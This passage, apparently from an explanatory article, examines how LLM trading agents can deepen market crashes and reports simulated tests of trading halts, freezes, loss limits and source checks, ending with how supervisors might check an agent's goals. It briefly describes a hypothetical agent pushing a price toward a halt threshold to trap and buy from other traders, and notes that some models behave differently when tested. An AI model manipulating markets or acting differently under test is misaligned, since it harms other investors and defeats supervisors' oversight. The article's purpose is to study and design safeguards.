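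Suppose a share has fallen from 100 pence to 94, and trading will stop for the day if it reaches 93. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a halt, after which the share will open at 88 the next morning. Otherwise, it expects the share to recover to 96. Waiting is worth 92 pence on average, so the agent sells at 94. If it put the chance of a halt at 20%, waiting would be worth 94.4 pence and it would keep the share. Each sale makes a halt more likely, so the first agents to sell give the others a reason to follow.

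A short pause gives agents much less reason to sell before a halt. If trading would stop for only 15 minutes and an agent expected to sell at 93 pence afterwards, waiting would be worth 94.5 pence even with a 50% chance of a halt. An agent that had learned from March 2020 might not rush to sell, while one that had learned from China might sell early.

An agent could also exploit the halt. Hall's imaginary agent Flo might push a price down towards the threshold for a halt, so that other traders sell to avoid being trapped by it, and then buy from them at low prices.

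Exchanges could make halts harder to anticipate. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that triggering a halt at high volatility, instead of at a fixed price, weakens the magnet effect. Chen suggested looking for direct signs of disorderly trading. Randomness would also help, as it does in London's auctions, but investors would find it harder to know when they could trade. There is no good evidence yet on how LLM agents behave near a threshold.

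### What happened when researchers simulated the controls

Wang and Saxena tested several controls in their crash simulation. One imitates the American pause in a single share. The others work on the agents themselves:

- A freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Ordinary software applies it without waiting for the LLM.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full holding, and a cap prevents it from holding more than 300 shares.
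- A source check lets an agent act on a news report only if a second source confirms it.

The table shows the average largest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False report | Outside sale of 120,000 shares | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| American-style pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit and cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
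| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In 300 runs with the false report, the price usually crashed, but the American-style pause never started because its limit moves with the average price. Suppose a share falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is $96.80, and the limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price stays above the limit all the way down. A sudden drop to $92 would have hit the limit immediately.

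The source check stopped crashes caused by the false report but did not stop agents from selling because the price was falling. It could also fail if a second outlet repeated the first outlet's report. In 2000, a fake press release about the company Emulex came through a real news wire and cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena showed the three LLMs a version of that release, the models sold in every case.

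The freeze worked against all three shocks. Having the agents decide every minute had deepened the outside crash to 35.9%, but the freeze and loss limit together kept the fall to 9.2%. The freeze also caused some unnecessary interruptions. In an ordinary hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

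The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what the agent does when it reaches it. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss that sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each sale pushed other agents past their own 3% loss threshold, and they sold too. Investors' stop-loss orders did similar damage in 2010.

These results are good evidence for fast controls outside the LLM, but the simulated conditions were favourable to them. Freezing the agents did little harm because the separate value traders kept buying throughout. In a real crisis, those buyers might also be AI agents, or might withdraw as the market makers did in 2010. Every agent also had the same controls, whereas real firms would adopt them unevenly. The LLMs' instructions didn't mention halts, so the agents had no chance to anticipate one.

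### What more resilient markets would need

Trading halts give buyers time to return, but can't create them. In the crash simulation with 400 agents, doubling the number of value traders reduced the outside crash from 17.3% to 8.6%, while halving the number deepened it to 31.6%.

In a real market, this would mean having more investors with spare cash, little debt and permission to buy when prices are falling. Spare cash usually earns less than shares or bonds in calm years and benefits the investors who hold it only in a crisis. Their buying also supports the price of shares held by investors who kept no cash, so investors acting alone will probably keep too little cash.

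### A public goal in an agent's objective

Breeden's other suggestion is to change what the agents want. She didn't say which public goals they might have or how designers would include them. One simple way would be to make an agent count the losses it causes other people:

Agent's score = its own profit − w × losses it causes others

The weight w is 0 for an agent that considers only profit and 1 for one that counts others' losses as much as its own. In the earlier example, each of the 51 banks could avoid losing about £500,000 by selling an extra £5 million of shares. That sale lowers the price by 0.1%, which costs the other 50 banks up to £2 million because they together hold £2 billion of the same shares. An agent would sell if w were below 0.25 and hold back if it were higher.

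The goal of not lowering prices has a serious flaw. If bad news has made a company worth less, selling moves its share price to where it should be. An agent with this goal would keep the share too expensive, and people who bought it in the meantime would lose money later. A better goal would be to avoid pushing prices away from their true value, but nobody knows that value for certain in a crisis.

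Narrower goals, such as having an agent slow its selling when bids become scarce, avoid some of this difficulty. Wang and Saxena tested something close to this by making each agent split its sale into four orders over four minutes. The false report no longer caused any crashes with 200 agents, but it still crashed the market in every run with 400 or more. The outside crash with 400 agents shrank from 17.3% to 11.2%.

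In the example, the bank whose agent held back would also have to pay for it. If the agent managed a pension fund, the cost would fall on people saving for retirement, and a fund manager with a duty to act in their interest might not be allowed to impose it. A rule for every firm would at least prevent competitors from gaining by ignoring the goal, but it could still shift costs in unexpected ways. Kirilenko and colleagues warned that if regulators made high-speed trading more expensive, the firms would pass the cost on, mostly to the investors with the least technology.

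Checking an agent's goal would be harder than writing it. A supervisor could read the agent's instructions, but training may have given it a different goal. Its documentation can also be wrong. Wang and Saxena compared published designs for trading agents with their released code and found that QuantAgent's code lacked both the risk-control agent and the stop-loss described in its paper.

Testing what the agent does would be more useful. A supervisor could put it through simulated crises in which a sale always costs others £2 million but saves the bank a different amount each time. If the agent sells when it would save £600,000 but not when it would save £400,000, its w is between 0.2 and 0.3. The supervisor could then compare the agent's real trades with the test results. Because some models behave differently in tests, the trading records would be more important evidence, though few of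 them would come from a crisis.

A limit outside the agent is much easier to check, because a supervisor can send an order that is too large and see whether the software rejects it.
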